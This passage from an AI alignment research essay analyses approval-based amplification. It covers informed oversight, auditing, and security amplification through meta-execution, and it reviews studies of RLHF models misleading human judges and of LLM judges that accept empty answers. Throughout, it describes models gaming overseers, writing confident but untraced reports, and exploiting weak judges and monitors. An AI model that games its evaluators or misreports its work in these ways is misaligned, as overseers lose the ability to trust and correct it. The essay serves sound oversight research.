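where R_weak is the weak classifier's rating, R_strong is a better judge's rating, and ε sets the size of the bias. Even a small ε could cut the share of correct answers considerably before the weak classifier's ratings dropped much. Someone watching only those ratings would have had little warning. Today's models are far stronger than the ones in this experiment, and picking the best of n leaves out the feedback effect of training, so the result can't tell developers how much search is safe now.

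### Why Christiano and Ought still moved towards approval

In a comment on Saunders's post, Christiano said he usually has reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step. One reason is that a model may be unable to match the behavior it is supposed to copy. In *Against mimicry*, he describes a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

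By most natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Failing matches the person on 5% of trials, and slow stacking never does. A common measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the same verdict. If r(x) and h(x) are the probabilities that the robot and the person do x, the divergence is

Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/h(x)).

It is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that stacks slowly, because the person never stacks slowly. Christiano sensibly proposes to maximize a quantity instead, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

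The same mismatch arises in amplification once the overseer becomes more capable than the model. A model that can't trace 14 logging statements may still be able to copy the layout and confident tone of a report by someone who did. Failed imitation can therefore produce the same empty report as approval-seeking, even though the model isn't seeking approval. An overseer who can recognize the empty report could instead reward one that honestly covers only four statements.

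To keep imitation within the model's reach, the amplified overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder only while the model keeps learning. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* tries to solve this problem by finding behaviour that both the person and the agent can learn. This shared behaviour excludes any task that either one can't do, so developers would have to make it more capable over many rounds, much as they strengthen the overseer in approval training.

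In March 2019, Ought, a nonprofit that tested amplification-like schemes on human participants, switched from having participants split up a task and combine the results to having them split up the work of judging finished answers. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a question asking for them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models already give good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from small parts. And a demonstration shows a model what to do but not which of its imperfect attempts is better, whereas a judgment can serve directly as a reward.

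Ought had found that producing answers by splitting tasks required extremely large trees, but judging answers also required large trees. In one tree, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought said at the time that it had not shown its method to work reliably. In a later Ought experiment, participants each saw one step of an argument about a film review. They could catch some invalid arguments, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even though no argument had more than five. The case for approval as a practical training signal was therefore stronger than the evidence that people could supply good approval on hard questions.

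Hubinger thinks approval training could make a system more capable than HCH, or less capable if models propose ideas that sound good but turn out to be useless. Developers will notice the problem if those failures show up quickly, but if they take a long time to appear, approval training will at first look better than it is, and developers may therefore choose it over imitation.

### Would a tree of people be safe?

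Hubinger's comparison treats HCH as the safer baseline, but some critics doubt that HCH would be safe or even useful. One objection is based on large organizations, which often fail even though most of their staff mean well. Someone who doesn't know a field may be unable to tell an expert from a confident fake, or to choose an adviser who can. If the question at the top of the tree leaves out what the person needs to know, the people below can't recover it.

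Defenders answer that the people in HCH would share values, which colleagues in a real organization rarely do, and could spend 99% of their effort on checking. Several teams could work on the same question and criticize one another's answers. Defenders argue that such caution makes HCH slow, or makes it report that it can't answer, but doesn't make it dangerous. Critics reply that someone has to direct the checking, and that a person who doesn't know which questions matter won't notice that the tree has missed them. This seems a serious objection to relying on HCH's answers, but it is a weaker argument that HCH would work against its users.

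A developer who chooses an honest person to copy also can't be sure of getting straight answers, even if the copy is faithful. Suppose someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and the person being copied knows that the answer "42" would save the world while any other answer would doom it. A good person would say "42", and so would a faithful copy. Less far-fetched cases could arise when the person thinks the user is asking the wrong question. Access to a vast tree may also change what someone is willing to do, much as a fortune might.

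Claims that HCH is safe also need to specify how capable it is. Developers could make it safe by telling everyone in the tree to answer only simple arithmetic questions, but it would then be useless. Supporters expect that careful instructions are more likely to leave HCH too weak than to leave it dangerous. That may well be true, but it means they have to show that HCH is both safe and useful under the same instructions.

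Cohen and Hutter offer a narrower defence of imitation, arguing that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking control of its behaviour. Even if they are right, an imitator could still give wrong answers about a program's safety, so their argument supports a weaker claim than amplification needs.

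These doubts lower the standard that approval training has to meet, but the approval-trained tree is still riskier than HCH. Both trees contain the same people, with the same blind spots. In HCH, a blind spot causes trouble when someone happens to run into it or searches where they shouldn't, whereas approval training searches by default and rewards the model for whatever the search finds.

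## How an approval-seeking answer misleads the amplified overseer

Suppose that 13 of the payment module's 14 logging statements mask user fields, as the subcall reported. The exception is the ninth, which runs only when a payment fails. It logs an error object that contains a copy of the customer's request, including the card number. The subcall answered "No leak" without tracing any of this, and H now has to score the answer with help from other copies of the model.

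### One judgement, step by step

H sees the question, the short report and a link to the module, which is several thousand lines long. H can't read the whole module but has time to ask helpers three questions.

H asks how many logging statements the module contains. The helper answers 14, and H confirms this with a text search. H then picks the ninth statement at random and asks whether it masks user fields. The helper replies that the statement writes an error object and names no user fields. H opens the file at that line and sees that this is true. H then asks whether the report is sound overall. The helper replies that the count is right and the masking follows the usual pattern. H gives the report nine out of ten.

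The helpers learned to answer this way in earlier training, when other overseers scored their answers to similar questions. Those overseers could count logging statements themselves and marked down wrong counts, so the helpers learned to count correctly. When the overseers asked about a single line, they checked only that line, so training rewarded an accurate description of it. Tracing the error object back through four other files would not have raised the score. When the overseers asked for an overall opinion, they had little except their own impression to judge it by, so training rewarded opinions that sounded like a competent reviewer's.

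H accepts the false "no leak" because of a true answer to the second question. To catch the falsehood, H would have to ask what the error object can contain, and H has no particular reason to think of that. A helper might volunteer a warning if past overseers had rewarded such warnings, but those overseers would have needed some way to tell useful warnings from useless ones.

### Answers H can't check and answers that change H's mind

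H cannot check some answers. For example, the program might send its crash reports to an outside company that won't show anyone its code. If H gives every answer about that company the same middling score, H won't believe anything false, but a guess will score as well as an investigated answer, so an approval-seeking subcall has no reason to investigate.

A persuasive wrong answer leaves H worse off than no answer. H might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the payment module leaks, because payment code often does, and lower that to 3% after reading the answer. Extra helpers can make this worse, since each reassuring reply lowers H's estimate further.

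An answer can also change how H judges later ones. Suppose the payment report adds that the program's framework strips user data from error objects, so reviewers needn't trace them. If H believes this, H will skip error objects in the other modules too, and may pass the rule on to other overseers. A model trained to imitate H would also learn the rule. A subcall scored only on its own answer includes the sentence because it helps this report pass, and the harm to later judgements is a side effect.

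Developers can lower the score of a report that fooled H if card numbers turn up in the log a month later. A changed standard is harder to correct, because the people looking for mistakes are now using it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's views that he endorsed, describes a more extreme danger, in which a strange input makes a whole group of well-meaning agents behave unpredictably. Security amplification is Christiano's proposal for making such inputs rarer.

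### Informed oversight

H lacked what Christiano calls informed oversight, which requires the overseer to know whatever the answerer knows that bears on the quality of the answer. H doesn't have to know everything about the program. If the subcall had traced all 14 statements and still missed the card number, the report would have been an honest mistake. But H didn't know that the subcall had traced nothing, which the subcall knew or could easily have known.

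In one of Christiano's examples, someone wants an agent to create original art. The overseer can't recognize plagiarism without knowing which paintings influenced the agent. If the agent looked them up while it worked, the overseer can check a record of what it looked at. If training stored them in the agent's weights, the overseer needs tools that developers may not have. In another example, an agent defends a computer network. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses an interface and still not know whether those bits are an attack.

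The overseer's scores don't have to be perfect, provided that the answerer can't tell where they go wrong. Christiano suggests a test for this: if an agent expects two outcomes to earn the same reward, it shouldn't be able to predict which one the overseer would really prefer. In symbols, let K be what the subcall knows, s(A) the score of answer A, and v(A) its real value to H. For any two answers A and B,

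if E[s(A) | K] = E[s(B) | K], then E[v(A) | K] = E[v(B) | K],

where E[· | K] is the average the subcall would expect given what it knows. The payment report fails this test. The subcall can expect nine out of ten with or without tracing the statements, but it can also predict that H would prefer a report based on real tracing.

Christiano objects to having H reject every answer whose grounds H doesn't understand, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A model trained on thousands of programs might learn that a certain coding style tends to go with leaks, even if no one can explain why. An overseer who rejects all such answers wastes much of what the model has learned, and developers who accept them will end up with more capable systems. More amplification may not solve this, because by the time the overseer understands one pattern, the model may have learned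 subtler ones. H also can't limit approval to answers with no hidden consequences, since any answer might have some.

The gap exists because training adjusts the model's weights over a huge number of examples. An overseer can study the same examples, but nobody has shown that this recovers everything the model learned from them. Imitative amplification has less of this problem because H writes the answer and usually knows the reasons for it. Developers would still want to understand what the trained model has learned, since it could behave differently from H on unusual inputs.

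Reading the model's reasoning would work well on a subcall that reasons, "This overseer won't open the other files." It helps less if training has strengthened a habit of writing clean reports, because the reasoning then contains no plan to deceive anyone. Developers could also compare successive versions of the model and retrain from just before the habit appeared. But H has just given the habit nine out of ten, so they may not recognize it as a fault.

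### Auditing the subcalls

The FAQ also responds to the objection that approval training only rewards looking good. Developers would train the model to explain why it gave an answer, in as much detail as an overseer wants. Overseers would then pick some answers at random, examine their explanations thoroughly, and penalize the model severely if anything looked subversive. The FAQ compares this to a tax auditor questioning a company about its expenses. A company can invent its figures, but they have to be consistent, and honest accounts are probably easier to defend. The FAQ says there is no guarantee that the model's explanations will be honest, and it describes getting a model to explain its own thinking comprehensibly as a major open problem.

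This is a better reply to worries about approval-seeking models than it may first appear. Such a model cares about its expected score, so a large enough expected penalty will deter it. Suppose a careless report scores g more than a careful one before any audit, and overseers audit a fraction a of all reports. An audit fails a careless report with probability d and a careful one with probability f, and failing costs L. Carelessness then pays if

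g > a(d − f)L.

Suppose g is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and overseers audit one report in 100. If audits fail 90% of careless reports and 10% of careful ones, any penalty above 12.5 is enough. If they fail 12% of careless reports and 10% of careful ones, the penalty has to exceed 500. If they fail both kinds at the same rate, no penalty works, because it falls equally on both.

Audits can detect approval-seeking answers fairly well at the bottom of the question tree. A programmer could spend a day inspecting the payment module, or make a payment fail with a test card and search the log for the card number. Auditing the root answer is much harder because it covers the whole program, and the overseer again depends on assistants. According to the FAQ, these assistants do most of the inspection, and the overseer trusts their judgements because they are already aligned. This argument is circular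 if the assistants seek approval.

The FAQ also says that a model might lead someone to a false conclusion through steps the person approves of. It says this isn't a dealbreaker, partly because a very capable human assistant could do the same by accident, and Christiano's agenda doesn't aim to prevent such accidents. This comparison understates the problem under approval training, because a human assistant might make a misleading argument once by accident, whereas training reinforces any argument that raises the score.

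### Whether the overseer stays stronger

Christiano's main hope is that the overseer is always stronger than the model it trains. The FAQ describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The new model ends up much weaker than the amplified overseer, which should therefore be able to see through any trick the model attempts. The overseer can also be slow. If it takes ten times as many resources to run as the model, that is manageable as long as it scores fewer than one answer in ten.

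An overseer made of H and ten approval-seeking copies is stronger in that the copies can read ten times as much code as one copy can. Together they could easily trace all 14 statements. But H learns only what the copies put in their replies, and each copy has learned to write the reply that scores best. So the copies may be able to find the leak without H ever hearing about it.

H can use the copies more safely by asking questions whose answers are easy to check. For each logging statement, H could ask a copy to quote the code that supplies the logged value, then ask another copy where that value comes from, and continue backwards until the card number appears. Every reply is a few lines of code that H can compare with the file, so the copies' aims matter little. If each of the 14 statements takes five steps, one report requires 70 questions. If all 100 questions at the bottom of the tree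 need as many, the total is 7,000. That is too many for routine scoring but could work for audits.

H can't settle other questions by checking a line of code, such as whether the program would leak data if customers used it in unplanned ways. One copy might judge a leak unlikely, and H could ask a second copy to assess that judgement, but the second reply would also be a judgement. Adding copies here makes the overseer more capable without giving H more reason to trust it.

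Even honest helpers might not be enough for informed oversight, because an overseer that is stronger than the model overall may still lack knowledge that the model has. A chess club may be stronger than any one of its members and still lose to a member who plays an opening that no one else in the club has studied. Christiano therefore wants the amplified overseer to know everything the model knows, which is a much stricter requirement than being better on average. His hope seems most plausible for questions that H can break down into visible facts, and much less plausible for questions whose answers ultimately rest on another copy's opinion.

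### Evidence from human judges

The clearest evidence that training can make a model better at fooling people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to get high scores from a second model that predicts people's ratings. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

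For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated the judgements of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated ordinary users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the researchers found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.

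| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated careful judges | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, imitated chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on running tests instead of reading the code. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward had caused the problem.

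The researchers also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity, which is one possible route to informed oversight. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this study's trained models. Nobody had instructed or designed these models to deceive, so the result fits the worry that there may be no deceptive plan to detect.

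These were small models by today's standards, and their judges were in a hurry. More recent human studies have used stronger models or given judges more time, but they didn't train the models against the judges. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The 106 participants, all freelancers, each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then had about 20 minutes to research the question. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct.

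Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. This resembles H asking copies of a model to help assess that model's report. Recchia and colleagues found that the list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, about what they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Ten others who never saw the model's answers scored 73%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested checks would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

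Participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research helped somewhat. But they seem to have counted any confirmed detail in the model's explanation as support for its conclusion, just as H did after confirming that there were 14 logging statements. Paying a later group $15 per correct answer did not remove the effect. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of help and that their results provide little evidence about better ones.

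They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed either alone. Many participants may simply have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If so, the result gives little reason to hope that H makes the team stronger, since models keep learning more of what people know.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with much newer models. The researchers told the models to persuade people by providing information, but did not train them further. In text conversations about British policy questions, the models shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Policy questions have no answer key, so these shifts don't measure how often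 people came to believe something false. Unlike an overseer, participants also had no duty to check the claims.

The number of claims the models made helps explain why they won, which is the more useful finding for oversight. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and this total predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the models made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Developers could therefore reduce this kind of persuasion by limiting answers to a few claims and having helpers check each one.

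Hackenburg and colleagues report that the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up after five to ten months. If overseers react similarly, one persuasive answer probably won't change their standards for long. But an overseer may read hundreds of answers from the same model each week, and people may turn a mistaken belief into a written rule before the belief fades.

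### Evidence from model judges

In a working system, models would do most of the judging, both as helpers and as stand-ins for H. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a serious weakness in such judges while training another model (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the correct answer and the trained model's response, and had to decide whether the response matched the answer. During one run, the trained model stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking correct.

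That run involved training against a judge. The researchers then measured the weakness without training, by giving a range of judges ten fixed responses with no real content to five sets of questions. Some responses were just a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often selected judges accepted them, and how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary responses. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

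| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained by the researchers | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people on most ordinary answers but accepts two-thirds of the empty ones. Developers who tested it only on ordinary answers would have thought it a good judge, and training would then have taught the model being trained to give empty answers. The judge was also given the correct answer, which an overseer in amplification usually doesn't have.

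Making the judge larger or giving it more time to think does not reliably fix the problem. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and fairly few false positives, while the two largest models accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

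Retraining worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled it wrong, and added it to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges rejected nearly all the empty responses, including openings that weren't in the new training data, and remained accurate on ordinary answers. This is encouraging for faults that developers have already found, but the low error rates were measured on fixed responses. A model trained against the new judge could learn to exploit a different fault.

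These judges are all old now, and newer ones may well reject a lone colon. A person would reject it at a glance, so occasional human scoring should catch an exploit this crude. Human scoring would be less reliable against the kind of exploit that Wen and colleagues found. They trained a programming model only against an automatic stand-in for human judges, yet some of its wrong programs passed every test that the human evaluators wrote.

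## Whether splitting the input protects the overseer

Training exposed a weakness in the judges that accepted a bare "Solution" as a correct answer. In 2016 Christiano proposed security amplification to make such weaknesses harder to find. It uses many copies of an overseer A to build a system A⁺ that is harder to attack than A. In his terms, an attack is an input that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Having more copies read the same argument doesn't help, because they will all fall for it. A separate proposal, reliability amplification, deals with copies that fail at random.

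Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an attack, not by the share of inputs that are attacks. If finding one takes exponentially long, nobody will come across one in practice. Each round of amplification should multiply the difficulty, with distillation between rounds. If this works, it would matter a lot for approval training, because Christiano hoped a more secure overseer could safely score very large searches.

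### Judging a report that nobody reads whole

Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which many copies of the overseer work on one input and each copy, or judge, sees only a small part of it. The basic unit is a message, which consists of text plus pointers to other messages or judges. A judge can follow a pointer, start a new judge, send a judge a message and read the reply, or finish by sending a reply of its own. Judges can also work within a budget, in which each operation uses one unit and a judge gives part of its remaining budget to any judge it consults.

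For the clean report on the payment module, the top judge receives the question "Is [report] an accurate account of [module]?", where the brackets stand for pointers that it hasn't followed. It asks another judge which claims [report] makes and receives two more pointers, [claim 1] and [claim 2]. It then asks other judges whether each claim is true of [module]. Many levels down, one judge looks at a single line of code, and another works out whether [claim 2] holds if [fact A] is true and [fact B] is false. No judge reads the whole report, so its confident tone is less likely to impress any of them.

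Before a judge reads a message, the system saves a copy of the judge. The next question can go to that copy, so a message that persuades one judge doesn't automatically affect the others.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's posts could easily confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on an input and reads as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer handles only inputs from a finite set, and this limit covers the answers to subquestions as well as the original question. The overseer passes on anything larger without reading it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders worked out roughly how much a judge could see at once with sets of these sizes:

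| What the judge sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any combination of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| An image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

If the set of possible inputs is finite, developers could in principle record a person's answer to each one and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth judges could.

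The restriction is meant to stop corruption from spreading. A corrupted high-bandwidth judge can pass the corrupting argument on to others, and a bigger tree has more places where the first corruption can happen. Saunders understood Christiano to see low-bandwidth oversight as the most likely solution, though not the only possible one. An advantage of high-bandwidth oversight is that developers could try some version of it right away.

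### The complexity argument

Christiano's case for meta-execution uses a measure of how unusual a question is. Imagine that a well-meaning person picks questions at random by any method they like. Half the time, they pick a random question and then take one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of arriving at the question Q, the complexity of Q in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

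A question that turns up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single judge, and let k₀ be the level at which questions become too simple to split. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A single judge is safe on every question simpler than k_A, because no simpler attack exists.
2. If k₀ is below k_A, the questions that are too simple to split are all safe.
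3. The group splits every question above k₀ into strictly simpler ones.
4. A question of complexity k_A could corrupt a judge who read it whole, but it reaches the group's members only as pieces simpler than k_A. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one member.
5. Developers can build a second group whose members are themselves groups, which makes the simplest attack more complex again.

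Suppose k_A is 27 bits and every split makes the pieces at least 5 bits simpler. An attack on the group has to leave at least one piece of 27 bits, so it needs at least 32 bits. An attack on a group of groups needs at least 37 bits. Each 5 bits added makes the attacker's search 32 times longer.

Whether splitting simplifies a question depends on how well the subquestion hides its origin. "When did [a] happen?" could come up in deciding whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that could lead to the subquestion Q′, then

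µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, so this formula guarantees that Q′ is simpler than its parent only if Q′ discards more than 5 bits of information about that parent. A subquestion that could equally well have come from any of 1,024 parents discards 10 bits, so it is at least 5 bits simpler than each of them.

By Christiano's count, the argument requires five things:

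- a procedure for splitting questions
- a suitable measure of complexity
- a reason to think that every question above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to think that every question below k₀ is safe
- a reason to think that the group behaves well as long as each member does.

Meta-execution is his candidate for the procedure. He was sure his measure of complexity was not the right one, and he expected someone to find a better one.

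He thought developers could test the safety of simple questions directly. One person writing a question every 30 seconds for a working year produces about 200,000, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that people looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random choice would. That makes it feasible to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack, and he would have been surprised if such a search found one against a careful overseer.

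The last requirement is the most doubtful under approval training. Christiano gives two ways well-behaved members could form a badly behaved group. One judge might ask "What does the user want?", and another might ask "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question seems harmless, but acting on both produces a plan that optimizes a rough model of the user's values and leaves no room for the user to correct it. The group might also select among ideas circulating within it until one takes hold because it spreads well. Approval training deliberately applies a similar selection.

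### Three imagined weaknesses

Christiano applied meta-execution to three hypothetical weaknesses and offered the results as grounds for hope, not as solutions. In the simplest case, a judge fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. The group can't rely on finding and banning the phrase, because the method has to work against attackers who are cleverer than the group. Under meta-execution, no judge has to read the attacker's whole sentence. Different judges handle different words, and another judge works with a description such as "the claim that [x] has property [y]". The judges can also vary their wording at random. An attacker then has to create a situation in which the group itself is likely to produce the phrase, which is much harder than sending it.

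Splitting the input protects the overseer only against rare phrases that make it fail. Christiano accepts that a judge who fails on a common phrase was not secure enough already. By that standard, a judge that marks "Let's solve this problem step by step" as a correct answer is not secure enough. Developers would first have to repair it, as Zhao and colleagues did by retraining.

An argument that convinces people without giving them good reason is harder to handle. Somebody eventually has to decide whether the argument is valid, however finely the group divides the words. But the group can divide the evaluation too. One judge can consider abstractly how to check whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. Another can ask whether the steps that led the group to accept the argument should have persuaded anyone. In Christiano's view, someone has evaluated an argument badly if they would no longer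 think it should have persuaded them once they fully understood how it did.

Christiano concedes that a bad argument might survive this scrutiny at every level. It convinces one judge, the record of how it did so looks sound to a second judge, the record of the second judgement looks sound to a third, and so on. Such an argument would be a fixed point of the procedure and would limit how much further rounds of amplification could help, because finding an attack could never become harder than finding that argument. Christiano struggled to construct a plausible example in which the argument was plainly wrong. He also wasn't sure whether to call an argument "unreasonably" convincing if people still endorse it after all that scrutiny.

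That is a poor reply when the question is whether a program leaks data, though it may be a fair one in philosophy, where we may have no better standard than surviving scrutiny. Suppose the payment report contains the argument that the ninth logging statement logs no user data because it writes an error object and the framework strips user data from error objects. The reasoning is valid, so judges can approve it at every level of analysis. But the premise about the framework is false, and the card number still ends up in the log. A judge can discover this only by reading the framework's code.

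Christiano's remaining case is an intuition that nobody can break down. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to explain how, and a few of these answers may be badly wrong. For example, someone might panic at a disturbing thought experiment and respond irrationally. An attacker could arrange for an important decision to depend on that response.

The group can't split the intuition, so Christiano suggests changing the argument around it. For example, if a decision rests on a reviewer's feeling that some code is safe, the group could show the reviewer similar code with a leak planted in it and see whether the feeling changes. He again doubts that we should call an intuition a weakness if it passes every such test.

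### When approval-seeking subcalls write the pieces

What a judge in this system reads depends on the original input, which an attacker may control, and on the group's own work in splitting that input up. Christiano hopes that this work will hinder the attacker. If approval-seeking subcalls do the work, however, it may help the attacker instead, because the subcalls decide which claims to extract from the report, how to describe them, and what to reply about each line of code.

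The complexity measure gives a rough idea of how much protection this could remove. A well-meaning person would produce a 27-bit attack by accident about once in 2²⁷ tries. But an approval-seeking subcall selects its messages for their score. Choosing the best of n messages can make a particular message up to n times as likely, which amounts to log₂ n bits of selection. In the example above, each split added 5 bits of security, so choosing the best of 32 messages can cancel the gain from one split. Training can apply far more selection than that. These estimates are for the worst case, because the highest-scoring message won't always exploit the judge.

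Low-bandwidth judges have a partial defence. If developers have verified that a judge behaves well on all 10⁸ inputs it can receive, no subcall can corrupt it. But a subcall can still mislead the judge with an ordinary but false reply, such as "Yes, line 9 masks user fields". The judge then reasons correctly from the reply and honestly passes on a falsehood. Christiano's argument concerns inputs that turn a cooperative judge against the group. It assumes that the other copies are honest and volunteer useful information, so it offers little protection against copies that lie or withhold it.

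The judge could check line 9 by following the pointer. Every chain of pointers about a program can end in a piece of the program itself, which no subcall wrote. This is probably the most useful feature of meta-execution against approval-seekers, but it protects judges only on the claims they trace all the way to the program.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, rates several training methods by a model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper models that oversee it. Imitative amplification gets a "high" for ability, because a model that consults copies of itself may know its own weak points. It gets a "low" for incentive, because the model has reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail. Methods that train a model on a helper's feedback, such as RLHF, get a "medium" for ability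 and a "high" for incentive.

The essay doesn't rate approval-based amplification, which seems to combine the worse rating from each. The judges are copies of the subcall, and the subcall earns reward for exploiting them. The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. The essay also warns that one adversarial part of a question tree could "infect" the rest, and that the adversary may just be the training algorithm.

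A result from the game of Go suggests that a system can use a great deal of computation to check its judgements and still have a weakness that a trained opponent can find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the researchers could still attack it when the search ran to 10 million steps, far more than it needs for superhuman play. KataGo sees the whole board, so this result doesn't test whether splitting the input helps.

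Christiano wrote that security amplification can't replace informed oversight or directly protect an overseer from the agent it is training. Without distillation, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and distillation already requires an overseer who knows what the new model knows. The method also removes only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those that training introduces, such as approval-seeking. He later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

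Yet when Wei Dai worried that reinforcement learning would exploit flaws in the overseer, Christiano replied that he mostly hoped to solve this with security amplification. The two positions are consistent only if developers solve informed oversight separately. Splitting the input won't tell the overseer what a subcall knows, but an overseer who already knows this could use splitting to resist manipulation.

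### What narrow judges lose

Wei Dai's main objection to low-bandwidth oversight is that some knowledge can be applied only to whole inputs. A translator learns from complete sentences in context and can't explain most of what they have learned, so a group that translates one word at a time can't use that knowledge. Christiano accepts this and expects that after enough rounds the group might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the group learns to make good use of outside sources, including human experts.

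He also thinks that narrow judges can still do some tasks that people do at a glance. Saunders quotes his description of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. They support "It's a cat" with claims about its ears, then support the claims about ears with claims about lines and angles, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win this game quite easily. But the game has two opposed players, and approval-seeking copies may not oppose each other.

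Wei Dai extends the objection from translation to helpfulness. Understanding what a user means, what they would object to and how to keep them in control also depends on knowledge people can't spell out. Narrow judges would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a request was ambiguous. Showing an outside expert large chunks of the input risks corrupting the expert, while showing only small chunks loses the information the judges wanted.

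This loss matters more when subcalls seek approval. An experienced reviewer might distrust the payment report because it is too tidy, or because it covers 14 statements without mentioning what happens when a payment fails. The reviewer has to see the whole report to notice either problem. A judge who reads ten words at a time is harder to win over but also less likely to become suspicious. High-bandwidth judges can still notice such problems but remain open to persuasion, so developers have to choose which risk to accept.

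In 2026 a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a related point about inspecting neural networks. Examining a network one neuron at a time can't rule out deception, because no single neuron is deceptive and deception lies in how the neurons interact. The pieces therefore have to be harmless in combination as well as individually. One way to get closer to this is to choose pieces that are simple and independent of one another.

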